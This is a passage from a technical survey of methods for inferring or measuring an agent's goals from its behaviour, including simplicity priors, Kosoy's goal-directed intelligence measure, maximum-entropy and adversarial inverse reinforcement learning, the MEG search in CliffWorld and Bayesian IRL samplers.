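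It follows that an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed with respect to tomorrow. The inequality is most useful when the score for the nearer time is low. If a system scores close to zero on everything through which it will affect next week, it has no detectable goal about next week either, and we can conclude this without knowing what such a goal might have been.

The condition on S is strict, though. Suppose a thermostat turns a radiator on for cold days and off for mild ones, and the two are equally common. It scores log 2 for keeping the room comfortable. But if S contains only the state of the radiator, the score is zero, because the radiator is on half the time. The theorem doesn't apply to this S, because the weather affects both the thermostat's decision and the room's temperature. S must also include the weather, which brings the score back to log 2. But the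 weather and the radiator are the thermostat's observation and action, and some utility function over those two variables fits any rule, including one that heats the room only on mild days.

As this example shows, the method is limited because moving S closer to the decision can only raise the score. The closest variables are the actions themselves, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score on them. We should therefore trust high scores on nearby variables much less than low ones.

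Choosing target variables is still hand-picking, but at a higher level, and it covers far more goals than a list does. In the corridor example, an experimenter who chose "the triangle's position" as the target would have covered the orange balloon without thinking of it, but would have missed a triangle whose goal was to make as many turns as possible. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be misleadingly low if a system's goal involves a variable that nobody thought to measure. They add that a variable's level of detail can also matter, for example whether it records two outcomes or a hundred.

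### Giving long goals less weight

Another remedy is to allow every goal but give less weight to those that take longer to describe. The standard method comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It gives each program in a chosen programming language, called the reference machine, a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Orseau and colleagues propose using these weights for all computable devices and, similarly, for all computable reward functions.

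Not knowing the goal in advance then lowers the score by only a limited amount. If the true goal takes 20 bits to describe, the mixture scores at most 20 × log 2, or 13.9 points, below someone who knew the goal from the start. Trivial goals also lose their advantage when the behaviour is complicated. Describing 100 random moves takes 200 bits, which lowers the score by 138.6 points, so a goal that rewards exactly those moves predicts them no better than a uniform guess.

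The penalty is much less effective when the behaviour is simple. "Turn right at every corner" is a short program, and so is a reward for turning right at every corner. More generally, for any device there is a trivial goal whose description is only slightly longer than the device's own.

Agents can also be redescribed as devices. One possible device contains a planner that reads a reward function, works out the best actions and outputs them, so it acts as an interpreter for agents. If this interpreter takes c bits, an agent whose goal takes ℓ bits can be rewritten as a device that makes the same moves and takes about ℓ + c bits. However long we watch, the evidence therefore can't favour "agent" over "device" by more than a factor of about 2^c.

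How much this matters depends on c. With a 10-bit interpreter, the evidence could never exceed about 1,000 to 1, but with a 1,000-bit interpreter, the limit would be a 302-digit number, too high to matter in practice. The value of c depends on the reference machine, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which reference machines are reasonable.

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's weights for devices with computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior. It penalises programs for their running time as well as their length, so a device that has to plan its moves gets less weight. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent description isn't penalised for planning time. If every device has a trivial goal, everything may start to look like an agent.

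To compensate, the paper suggests squaring the penalty on goals, so that a goal of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). A trivial goal that needs 200 bits to copy a behaviour would then be penalised as much as a 400-bit goal was before. Even when doubled, the length of a goal such as winning at Go would be small compared with the huge table of weights it explains. This is the right kind of change, but the paper offers the number 2 only as an example. A different number would move the boundary between agents and devices, and the theory doesn't determine where that boundary should be.

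### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, has proposed a measure that needs no such adjustment. It compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it.

She first observes that any policy is optimal for some combination of a goal and a set of beliefs. Trivial goals can make any policy optimal, but so can trivial beliefs. For example, a system that sits still all day is rational if it believes that moving would cause a catastrophe. The measure therefore has to limit both goals and beliefs.

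In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g (where g is a positive number) if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ζ (zeta) is the set of beliefs that we attribute to the system, in the form of a probability distribution over how its environment might behave. "Does at least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility as π according to these beliefs.
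- ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives some probability to every environment in a very broad class and more to the simpler ones.
- D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attributed beliefs depart from the standard ones. It is large for dogmatic beliefs, such as certainty that moving is fatal.
- C is a measure of complexity. It adds up the length of a program, the memory needed to prepare and run what the program describes, and the logarithms of the times that the preparing and the running take, with an adjustable price on each.

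The logarithms make the penalties for running time and program length comparable. Trying every string of n bits takes about 2^n steps, so after taking the logarithm, the search adds about the same penalty as writing the right n bits into the program.

As an invented example, suppose it takes 200 units to describe the goal of winning at chess, 100 to describe a player's beliefs, and 10,000 to describe the simplest policy that wins as often as the player does. Then g is 10,000 − 300 = 9,700. Describing a player by its goal saves the most when the goal is easy to state but hard to achieve. The simplest policy that does as well as π can't be more complex than π, so g can never be greater than C(π). A rock therefore scores much lower than the chess player, because the policy of doing nothing has almost no complexity. Adding useless complications to a policy doesn't raise g either, because a simpler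 policy without them would do equally well.

A critic raised the trivial goal with her as an objection. For any policy, one can build a reward that is highest when the agent follows that policy. The policy then amounts to this reward plus a short wrapper that picks the action with the highest reward. The critic argued that a policy can therefore never be much more complex than its reward, and asked how g could ever be large.

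Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward but not of others. Building the policy into the reward makes C(U) about equal to C(π), so g is about 0 and her measure doesn't have to exclude trivial goals explicitly. A policy needs a different reward, much simpler than the policy itself, to get a high g.

The critic's point resembles a worry Kosoy had at first. The phrase "the best policy for U and ζ" seems to describe an optimal policy in only a few more bits than U and ζ take. If that were always a usable description, no optimal policy could be much more complex than its goal, and g would always be small. She concluded that C had to include computation, because finding the best policy can take enormous effort even when the goal is easy to state.

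She later corrected this, noting that a version with no limits on computation also works. It replaces C with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and uses Solomonoff's prior as ζ₀. Although every hypothesis in that prior is computable, the prior as a whole is not, so no program can carry out the instruction "find the best policy for this prior", however short the instruction is. If no computable policy can match π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed. Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant.

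The unlimited version can give a low score to a program that pursues its goal extremely well. For example, a program that searches through possible plans for an astronomically long time might do this and still be very short, and g can't exceed the program's length. When a commenter raised this about a later form of the measure, Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she regards the unlimited version as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computation. She has also listed how much computation it takes to evaluate g as an open question.

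### Separating goals from mistakes

All of these methods assume something about how a system turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, where the planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the observed policy π if the planner turns the reward into that policy (p(R) = π).

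They show that behaviour alone puts no limit on the goal. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always producing the same policy. This remains true if we know the environment perfectly and can predict everything the person will do, so more observation can't help. Whatever an assistant did to serve the person's unknown goal, there would be some possible goal for which its regret (how far it falls short of the best policy) was at least half the worst possible.

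One would hope that a preference for simple explanations solves this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, and they point to three pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always outputs π;
- the trivial goal, with a greedy planner that takes whichever action pays most right now;
- the negative of the trivial goal, with a planner that takes whichever action pays *least*.

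All three are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Suppose that someone found the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. Each of them is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant. (The proof assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. In a language designed for the purpose, the true explanation could have the code "0" and be the simplest of all.)

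Reversing signs is also a problem for sensible explanations. If (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, so does the pair in which they want the exact opposite of R and always do the opposite of what would achieve it. This reversed pair takes only a few extra bits to describe. For example, a good chess player's moves also fit someone who wants to lose but judges moves so badly that they keep choosing ones that help them win.

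The last step of the argument is that a *reasonable* account of a person is more complex than the three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it with examples, such as an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their goals and biases would have to include how large this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone does not contain such details, because someone has to decide which parts of the behaviour count as mistakes, and people from different cultures decide this differently. The argument is plausible for human beings but less convincing for a chess program, because "wants to win and searches ten moves ahead" is both reasonable and short.

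None of the degenerate explanations gives Kosoy's measure, g, a value much above zero. If the reward is zero, every policy does equally well, including very simple ones. The trivial goal is as complex as the policy π. For the negative of the trivial goal, π is the worst policy, so some simple policies do at least as well. Simple policies can also lose at least as well as the chess player who supposedly wants to lose.

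The measure avoids goals that fit any behaviour because it constrains the planner. A system gets credit for a goal only if its behaviour is good at achieving that goal, given the system's own beliefs. This can pick out the wrong goal for systems that make systematic mistakes. The essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. The wasp presumably wants sugar, but "it wants to be in the trap" predicts its path better. Kosoy's definition can handle this mistake, because ζ can include the wasp's false belief that it will get out again, but the definition has no similar way to represent errors in reasoning.

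The essay proposes allowing for errors of every kind by including the system's picture of the world, its knowledge and its reasoning in the explanation along with its goal. But it also conjectures that any one of these four parts, if made complex enough, can account for any behaviour by itself. Allowing for more kinds of error makes it possible to describe the wasp properly, but it also creates more ways for an explanation to be trivial.

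Kosoy has offered a conjecture that she says opposes Armstrong's position. Informally, it is that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. Suppose a policy has a very high g under one combination of goal and beliefs, and also under a second. If the conjecture is true, a system that perfectly pursued the second goal would do almost as well by the standards of the first as a system that perfectly pursued the first. The two interpretations might look different, but it would hardly matter which one we acted on.

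A critic objected that this wouldn't identify the goal, because two different utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that her aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't always require knowing the goal exactly. She also said she thinks her conjecture is false as formally stated, although some other version might be true. A later conjecture, that two utility functions with the same perfectly rational policy must agree locally up to rescaling, also failed. A reader pointed out that one can change the utility of events that follow an action the policy never takes while the policy stays optimal.

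Even a corrected version of Kosoy's conjecture would not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The theorem assumes nothing about how rational the system is, while the conjecture covers only systems that are very good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about the goal or the planner that no observation can supply, which they call normative assumptions. "This system is highly competent" is one such assumption. It may be reasonable for a champion chess program, but it is much riskier for a person, a wasp or a half-trained neural network.

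## Searching by gradient ascent over a parametric family of goals

A reward function can contain adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, "the kitchen is worth *a* and the hall is worth *b*" describes a different goal for each choice of *a* and *b*, so the formula covers infinitely many goals. Gradient ascent can search such a family without testing every goal in it. It starts from arbitrary parameters, works out which small change would make the observed behaviour more probable, makes that change, and repeats until no small change helps.

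### Weights on chosen features

Many later methods build on maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the researcher chooses, such as whether a cell in a maze is red or how far it is from a wall:

R(state, action) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

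The search has to find the weights θ. If a model policy collects, on average, the same total of every feature as the system does, it earns the same average reward as the system under any weights, including the true ones, which we don't know. Many policies match these totals, so the method follows the principle of maximum entropy and takes the most random one. Ziebart and colleagues proved that this choice also gives the smallest prediction error in the worst case.

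"Random" here refers to causal entropy, which adds up how uncertain each action is, given only what the system could know when it acted. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had earlier measured randomness over whole trajectories in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on driving routes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the earlier formula can go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. In their example, an agent can reach a state worth 1 by a safe path, or take a shortcut that leads there half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. The earlier formula treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome by giving up log 2, or 0.69, points of reward. It may therefore predict that an impatient agent takes the shortcut, although the safe path is always better on average.

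The most random policy that matches the feature totals is a soft-optimal policy for the weighted sum, with β equal to 1. To find the weights, the method computes this policy for the current weights, compares its feature totals with the system's, and changes each weight by

learning rate × (system's average total − model's average total)

If the system crosses five red cells per run and the model crosses only two, gradient ascent raises the weight on red. For a single agent, the log-probability of the behaviour is concave in the weights, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Small steps uphill therefore lead to the best weights from any starting point.

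Ziebart and colleagues tried this on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, by sampling noisily from an optimal controller. An older method, which looked for a cost function that would make them optimal, did poorly because no optimal flight had the same features as the demonstrations. Maximum causal entropy IRL allows for errors, and a controller optimised for its inferred costs hovered at least as well as the demonstrations.

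### From weighted sums to any smooth family

A weighted sum leaves out many goals. If the features are the colours of nearby cells, for example, no set of weights can pay for exactly four blue cells and pay nothing for three or five. MacDermott and colleagues allow any family of utility functions that varies smoothly with its parameters, including a neural network. The score for the whole family is the highest score of any member:

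MEG(π, family) = max over θ of MEG(π, U_θ)

MEG already includes a search for the best β, so the new search adjusts θ and β together. In an MDP, it starts with some values for both and repeats these steps:

1. Run soft value iteration (the softened backward pass described earlier) for the current utility function U_θ and the current β.
2. Turn the resulting action values into a soft-optimal policy, which serves as the model.
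3. Calculate the gradient in β: g_β = E_π[U_θ] − E_model[U_θ].
4. Calculate the gradient in the parameters: g_θ = E_π[∇U_θ] − E_model[∇U_θ].
5. Add α × g_β to β and α × g_θ to θ, where α is the learning rate.

When the search stops, the final model policy gives the MEG in the usual way.

The gradient in β compares how much utility the system and the model obtain. If the system obtains more, the model makes too many mistakes, and β goes up. The gradient in θ uses ∇U_θ, which lists how much the utility would change if each parameter rose slightly. If the utility function is a table with one number per cell, the gradient for a cell is the difference between how often the system visits it and how often the model does. The search raises the value of cells that the model visits too rarely and lowers the value of those it visits too often. If the utility function is a neural network, the search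 passes the same differences backwards through the network to adjust its weights.

MacDermott and colleagues note that recordings of the system's behaviour aren't enough by themselves, because calculating the model's reward and the states it visits requires the ability to run policies in the environment.

Line 8 of the printed algorithm needs correcting before it is implemented. It sets the new θ to *β* plus the step instead of θ plus the step, which is almost certainly a misprint, since in a neural network it would overwrite every weight with nearly the same number. The gradient in θ also leaves out a factor of β. This changes only the size of the step while β is positive, but if β became negative, the step would go downhill.

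### The mouse with an unknown utility

The mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 shows how the search works with a single parameter. Let the cheese be worth θ and its absence 0. Only the product of β and θ affects the model's choices, so we can fix β at 1.

The search starts at θ = 0, where the model is indifferent and gets the cheese half the time. The slope of the utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so the gradient is the difference between the two success rates:

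0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

With a learning rate of 1, θ becomes 0.3. The model then gets the cheese 57% of the time, and the next gradient is 0.23, which takes θ to 0.53. The steps keep shrinking until the model also succeeds 80% of the time. Solving exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 1) = 0.8 gives θ = log 4, or about 1.39. The MEG is then 0.19, the same as when we supplied the utility function ourselves. With the misprint in line 8, θ would settle at about 1.06.

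For the mouse that runs away with probability 0.8, the first gradient is −0.3 and the search ends at θ = −1.39. The sign of θ therefore distinguishes the two mice, as the sign of β did before. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the gradient never reaches zero, so θ grows without bound and the score approaches its maximum without reaching it.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested their search in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing it one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points for being on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

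A neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units defined the family of goals by assigning a utility to each state. The rewards couldn't depend on the agent's actions, which excluded trivial goals that reward each action directly. The researchers calculated two scores for every policy. One used the reward the policy was built to pursue, and the other came from a search over the network's parameters, averaged over several random starts.

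In the first experiment, the policies were epsilon-greedy, and epsilon ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Epsilon | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random, which shows that the search, with a network of this size, didn't find a convincing goal in behaviour without a goal.

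The gap in the first row is harder to explain. A policy that makes the best move about nine times in ten scores only 2.4 for the reward that defines its best moves, while the search finds a utility function that scores 26.1. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the likely cause is that the epsilon-greedy policy makes different mistakes from a soft-optimal one. It is as likely to step off the cliff by mistake as to make a harmless detour, and a soft-optimal policy with a high β gives such a step very low probability. The best β for the true reward is therefore low, which makes the model's other predictions closer to uniform. The search can instead find a utility function under which these mistakes lose less utility. If this is right, part of the high score comes from adjusting the goal to make up for a wrong model of mistakes.

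The second experiment used optimal policies, so there were no slips. The researchers made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the policy's own reward | MEG found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the policy's own reward drops as the goal gets larger, apart from a small rise at four squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well on a reward is weaker evidence of deliberately pursuing it when many policies do well on it. The search scores stay high because, they say, the policy heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behaviour better than the reward it was optimal for.

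This happens because a large goal region creates ties. If the policy is optimal, the best β is infinite, and the model spreads its probability over all the optimal moves, but the real policy may always choose the same one. Each time the model splits its probability evenly between two moves and the policy's choice is predictable, the score loses log 2, or 0.69 points. A narrower goal can break the tie in favour of the move the policy makes. With four squares, the gap between the two scores is 16.5 points, so on average a single run favours the goal found by search by a factor of about 15 million.

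The evidence for a narrower goal is indirect. The paper maps where the policies spend their time, and with four goal squares the policy keeps to one part of the region. But the paper doesn't map the utility function that the network learned. If the explanation is correct, the search worked as intended, because it found a better predictor of the behaviour. It still didn't recover the goal that the researchers had used to construct the policy, and the two goals would predict different behaviour if someone blocked the nearest squares.

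### A low score can mean a failed search

With one goal square, the search found an average MEG of 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the known reward. A network with 256 hidden units can assign any values to 40 squares, as long as its inputs distinguish them, so the family includes the environment's reward and the family's highest MEG must be at least 37.8. The search therefore missed the maximum, either because it got stuck or because it ended too early.

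MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the utility a neural network outputs isn't a simple function of its weights, so the score can have many local peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest. The result is only a lower bound on the family's true MEG.

A small change to the mouse example shows how this happens. Suppose the cheese is worth θ³ − θ instead of θ. This formula can still produce every possible value for the cheese, so the right goal is in the family. At θ = 0 the cheese is worth nothing, as before, and a higher value would improve the prediction. But near θ = 0, the formula gives a higher value when θ falls. The search therefore lowers θ and stops at θ = −0.58, where the cheese is worth 0.38 and any small change in θ makes the prediction worse. The score there is 0.10. The best score, 0.19, is at θ = 1.41, which the search can't reach without first lowering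 the score.

The failed search in CliffWorld still found half of the evidence. In a larger problem it might find almost none, and researchers would then report the same result as for a system with no goal, that no utility function in the family predicts the behaviour much better than chance. The researchers could see the shortfall in CliffWorld only because they knew the reward and could calculate its score. For an unfamiliar system, they would have no such score to compare the result with.

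Running the search from many starting points helps because each run gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the highest score is the best estimate of it. The CliffWorld tables report averages, which lose some of this information. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that they found the best goal, because they may all miss it for the same reason.

Calculating a ceiling can also help. No model can predict a policy better than the policy's own probabilities do, so MEG can't exceed the score those probabilities would get. For the mouse this ceiling is 0.19, which proves that no better goal exists. But if the score is well below the ceiling, we can't tell whether the search failed or the behaviour doesn't fit any goal in the family.

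High scores are more reliable if the calculation uses the system's real action probabilities. If it uses a limited number of recorded runs, a flexible network may fit chance patterns in those runs, which can make the score too high. Someone would have to check the goal on runs the search didn't use.

### Deeper networks and adversarial training

Researchers had used neural networks for inverse reinforcement learning well before MEG. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a network and trained it on the difference between the demonstrator's visits and the model's. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original justification, based on matching features, doesn't hold for a nonlinear reward, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

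In one test, Wulfmeier and colleagues used a map whose cells were randomly red or blue. The reward for a cell was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3×3 block around it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. In the demonstrations, 30% of the actions were random. The network reconstructed this reward with high accuracy and did well on new maps, while a weighted sum failed and a more flexible statistical method (a Gaussian process) needed many more demonstrations. Gradient ascent therefore found a complicated goal that nobody had listed as a candidate, although the researchers had given the network the colours of exactly the nine cells that determined the reward.

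They then replaced the ready-made features with the raw contents of each cell and let the network learn which neighbours to combine. This version needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached the earlier version's. In a separate test on another map, adding irrelevant colours to the input made the network slightly more prone to overfitting.

All of these methods plan again after every change to the reward. Adversarial IRL, which *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, avoids this by training a policy alongside the reward. The policy learns to imitate the system. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the system's actions from the imitator's, using a function f in

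D(state, action) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(action | state))

where π is the imitator's policy and D is the estimated probability that the action came from the system. Once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator can do no better than guess. D is then ½ everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the system's own action probabilities.

This is one of the trivial goals described earlier. To get a more useful answer, adversarial IRL splits f into parts:

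f = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

The function g is the inferred reward. The function h is supposed to absorb everything else, and in the ideal case it equals the long-term value of the state, up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer prove that g then matches the true reward up to a constant, but only under strong conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have a deterministic outcome (which the wind in CliffWorld rules out), and training must reach its global optimum, which is not guaranteed.

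The last condition is that the environment links all its states in a particular way. A chessboard on which the agent must always move to a neighbouring square fails this condition, because the agent alternates between black and white squares whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, we could make every black square worth 0.9 more and every white square worth 1 less without changing the best behaviour. If we then allowed the agent to stay where it was, the altered reward would give it a new reason to stop on a black square. Gleave and Toyer couldn't determine whether standard test environments meet this condition.

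Later work has studied these conditions more closely. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how recovering a transferable reward depends on the environment and on the algorithm that trains the imitator, and proposes combining two such algorithms. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that data from several environments can produce a reward that transfers to new ones, even if the data don't fully determine the reward. The environments have to differ enough in how actions lead to states (formally, their transition matrices must be linearly independent). Using several environments improves on searching in one, but it doesn't remove the local peaks.

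The original approach is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations, again selecting the most random policy that matches the expert's feature statistics.

### What the network can't discover

A neural network can combine its inputs in many ways, but someone has to choose the inputs. The CliffWorld network assigned utilities to states, so with the agent's square as the state, it couldn't represent the goal of visiting two squares in a particular order. Adding a record of past squares would fix this, but it could also bring back trivial goals.

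The architecture also rules out some goals or makes them harder to find. Wulfmeier and colleagues used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere on a map. Their method for raw inputs therefore needs a world that fits on a regular grid, and it assumes that the same local pattern should get the same reward wherever it occurs. A network whose filters cover only a 5×5 block can't represent a goal that depends on something three cells away. *Watch This* (2016) applied the method to route planning in cities and used a pooling layer, which made the network less sensitive to a feature's exact position. This may well help with streets and pavements, but it would make a goal that depended on exact position harder to find.

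Training usually also penalizes large weights. This discourages some complicated rewards, but it isn't a simplicity prior in the earlier sense, because it measures the size of the weights and not the length of the goal's description.

Sometimes the way a program ends a run reveals information about the goal. Gleave and Toyer describe a simulated hopping robot whose run ends when it falls. A constant positive reward at every step is enough to make the robot hop in a way that looks competent, because it collects more reward the longer it stays upright. Some network designs allow only positive rewards, so a policy trained on those rewards may do well regardless of what the network has learned about the goal. Gleave and Toyer recommend runs of fixed length, which avoid the problem.

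For language-model agents, even the choice of inputs is unclear, since a conversation has no obvious equivalent of a square on a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that IRL's assumptions about behaviour and rewards are unlikely to hold for such agents. This is one reason the paper looks for information about goals in the model's activations. MacDermott and colleagues hope to connect the two approaches by searching over utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. The candidate goals could then refer to anything the network represents, including things no researcher thought to measure. But the hidden states just before an action largely determine that action, so the search could easily find a utility function that rewards the network for whatever it was about to do.

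## Searching by sampling reward functions

Gradient ascent returns one goal, which may be better only than the goals closest to it. Sampling methods instead draw many reward functions at random and use the observed behaviour to weight each one. Some return a collection of plausible goals, while others only estimate how often a random goal fits the behaviour.

### A probability for every goal

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start from the problem that behaviour usually fits several goals. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state, and its next move from there leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. The agent could value any of the three. Reporting a single reward function would hide this ambiguity, so they calculate a probability distribution over all reward functions.

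The calculation starts with a prior that gives each state a random reward. If we know nothing about the goal, the prior can be uniform between a minimum and maximum reward. If most states probably don't matter, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior keeps most rewards near zero. For tasks with a few target states, a beta distribution favours rewards at the two extremes.

The likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under a given reward function R, has almost the same form as a soft-optimal policy, with α in place of β:

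P(action | state, R) = exp(α × Q\*(action)) / Σ exp(α × Q\*)

Q\* is the value of taking an action and then acting perfectly, whereas a soft-optimal policy's action values also allow for later mistakes. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the observed actions.

With more than a few states, nobody can calculate the posterior's average directly. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and visits each one about as often as its posterior probability warrants:

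1. Lay a grid with spacing δ over the space of reward functions and start at a random point R.
2. Compute the optimal policy for R.
3. Pick a neighbouring grid point R′ at random.
4. Calculate the action values for R′ as if the policy hadn't changed. This is cheap, because for a fixed policy the values are a linear function of the rewards.
5. If some action now beats the one the policy takes, update the policy. The new optimal policy is usually close to the old one, so this takes only a few steps.
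6. Move to R′ with probability min(1, posterior of R′ / posterior of R). Otherwise stay at R. Then go back to step 3.

Suppose the cat from the earlier example chose the kitchen over the hall ten times out of ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model gives each of these choices a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.9α × (kitchen − hall))), where "kitchen" and "hall" are the rewards of the two rooms. Let α be 10, and let the walk be at a point where the kitchen's reward is 0.2 and the hall's is 0.1. If the walk proposes raising the kitchen's reward to 0.3, the ten choices become about 6.6 times as probable, so it always accepts. If it proposes lowering the kitchen's reward to 0.1, the ten choices become only about 3% as probable, so it accepts about 3% of the time.

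PolicyWalk sometimes accepts a goal that fits worse than the current one, so it can leave a local peak where gradient ascent would get stuck. Moving from one peak to another may take a very long time if the goals between them fit badly.

The output is a long list of sampled reward functions. If we assume the cat never makes mistakes (a very large α) and use a uniform prior from −1 to 1, the samples cover every pair of values in which the kitchen is worth more than the hall. Their average is ⅓ for the kitchen and −⅓ for the hall.

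Ramachandran and Amir recommend this average and prove that the optimal policy for it loses the least reward in expectation over the posterior. The average is therefore a good choice for a robot that has to act on an uncertain goal, but it is less useful for identifying the goal. In the example with three possible target states, the average would give some value to all three even if the agent cares about only one, while the list of samples keeps the three possibilities separate.

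The paper also proves that the walk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows as N² log(1/ε) for N states and an error of ε. However, the proof requires a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. If α stays the same, such small rewards make every action almost equally likely, so the observations hardly change the prior. The paper treats the limit as harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards, but doing so doesn't fix this problem.

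The proof also drops the sum in the likelihood, as though it were the same for every reward function. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward of every state raises every Q\* by 1. This doesn't change the predicted behaviour, but it multiplies the score of each observed action by exp(α) if the sum is left out. Implementations need to keep the sum.

The experiments used random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated agent hadn't quite finished learning, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases, Bayesian IRL came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm. In a 16-state environment, the samples also closely resembled the set of rewards that would have produced the same trajectory, a comparison that tests the distribution more directly.

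Newer samplers need less work per step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a method that scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous spaces. Its steps are simple enough that it can use gradients to choose where to move next.

### Letting the behaviour propose the goals

PolicyWalk has to search over a separate reward value for every state, though most states may have nothing to do with the goal. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) uses much simpler candidates. Each is a subgoal, a reward function that gives a fixed positive reward in one state and zero in all others. To explain complicated behaviour, the method divides the observed actions into groups and gives each group its own subgoal.

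The prior over groupings is a Chinese restaurant process, which doesn't require the number of groups to be fixed in advance. Observation i starts a new group with probability η/(i − 1 + η), and otherwise joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size. If η is 1, for example, the tenth observation starts a new group with probability 1/10. The prior favours explanations with few subgoals.

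The candidate subgoals are the states in which the demonstrator took an action. The algorithm solves the planning problem once for each of these states and stores the results. It then alternates between two kinds of random draw. For each group, it draws a subgoal, favouring those that make the group's actions probable. For each action, it draws a group, favouring large groups and those whose subgoal explains the action. (The printed formula for drawing a subgoal adds up the probabilities of the group's actions. The model requires multiplying them.)

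Michini and How tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with walls, where a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. A demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn, and after 100 iterations the most probable explanation placed all three in the right cells. In another test, the demonstrator visited four subgoals and ended where it began. Three older methods, including Bayesian IRL, failed to find a reward function that predicted its moves, because they used a single reward function to explain the whole loop. The new method found all four subgoals. After about 15 seconds of preparation, it took 0.21 seconds per iteration, compared with 3.27 for Bayesian IRL.

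This reduces hand-picking because a person no longer has to name the target cells. But it assumes that the demonstrator eventually reaches every subgoal. In the corridor example, the triangle made ten upward moves towards an orange balloon but hadn't reached it yet. The candidates would be the ten cells it moved from, which don't include the balloon's cell, and the tenth move would lead away from all of them.

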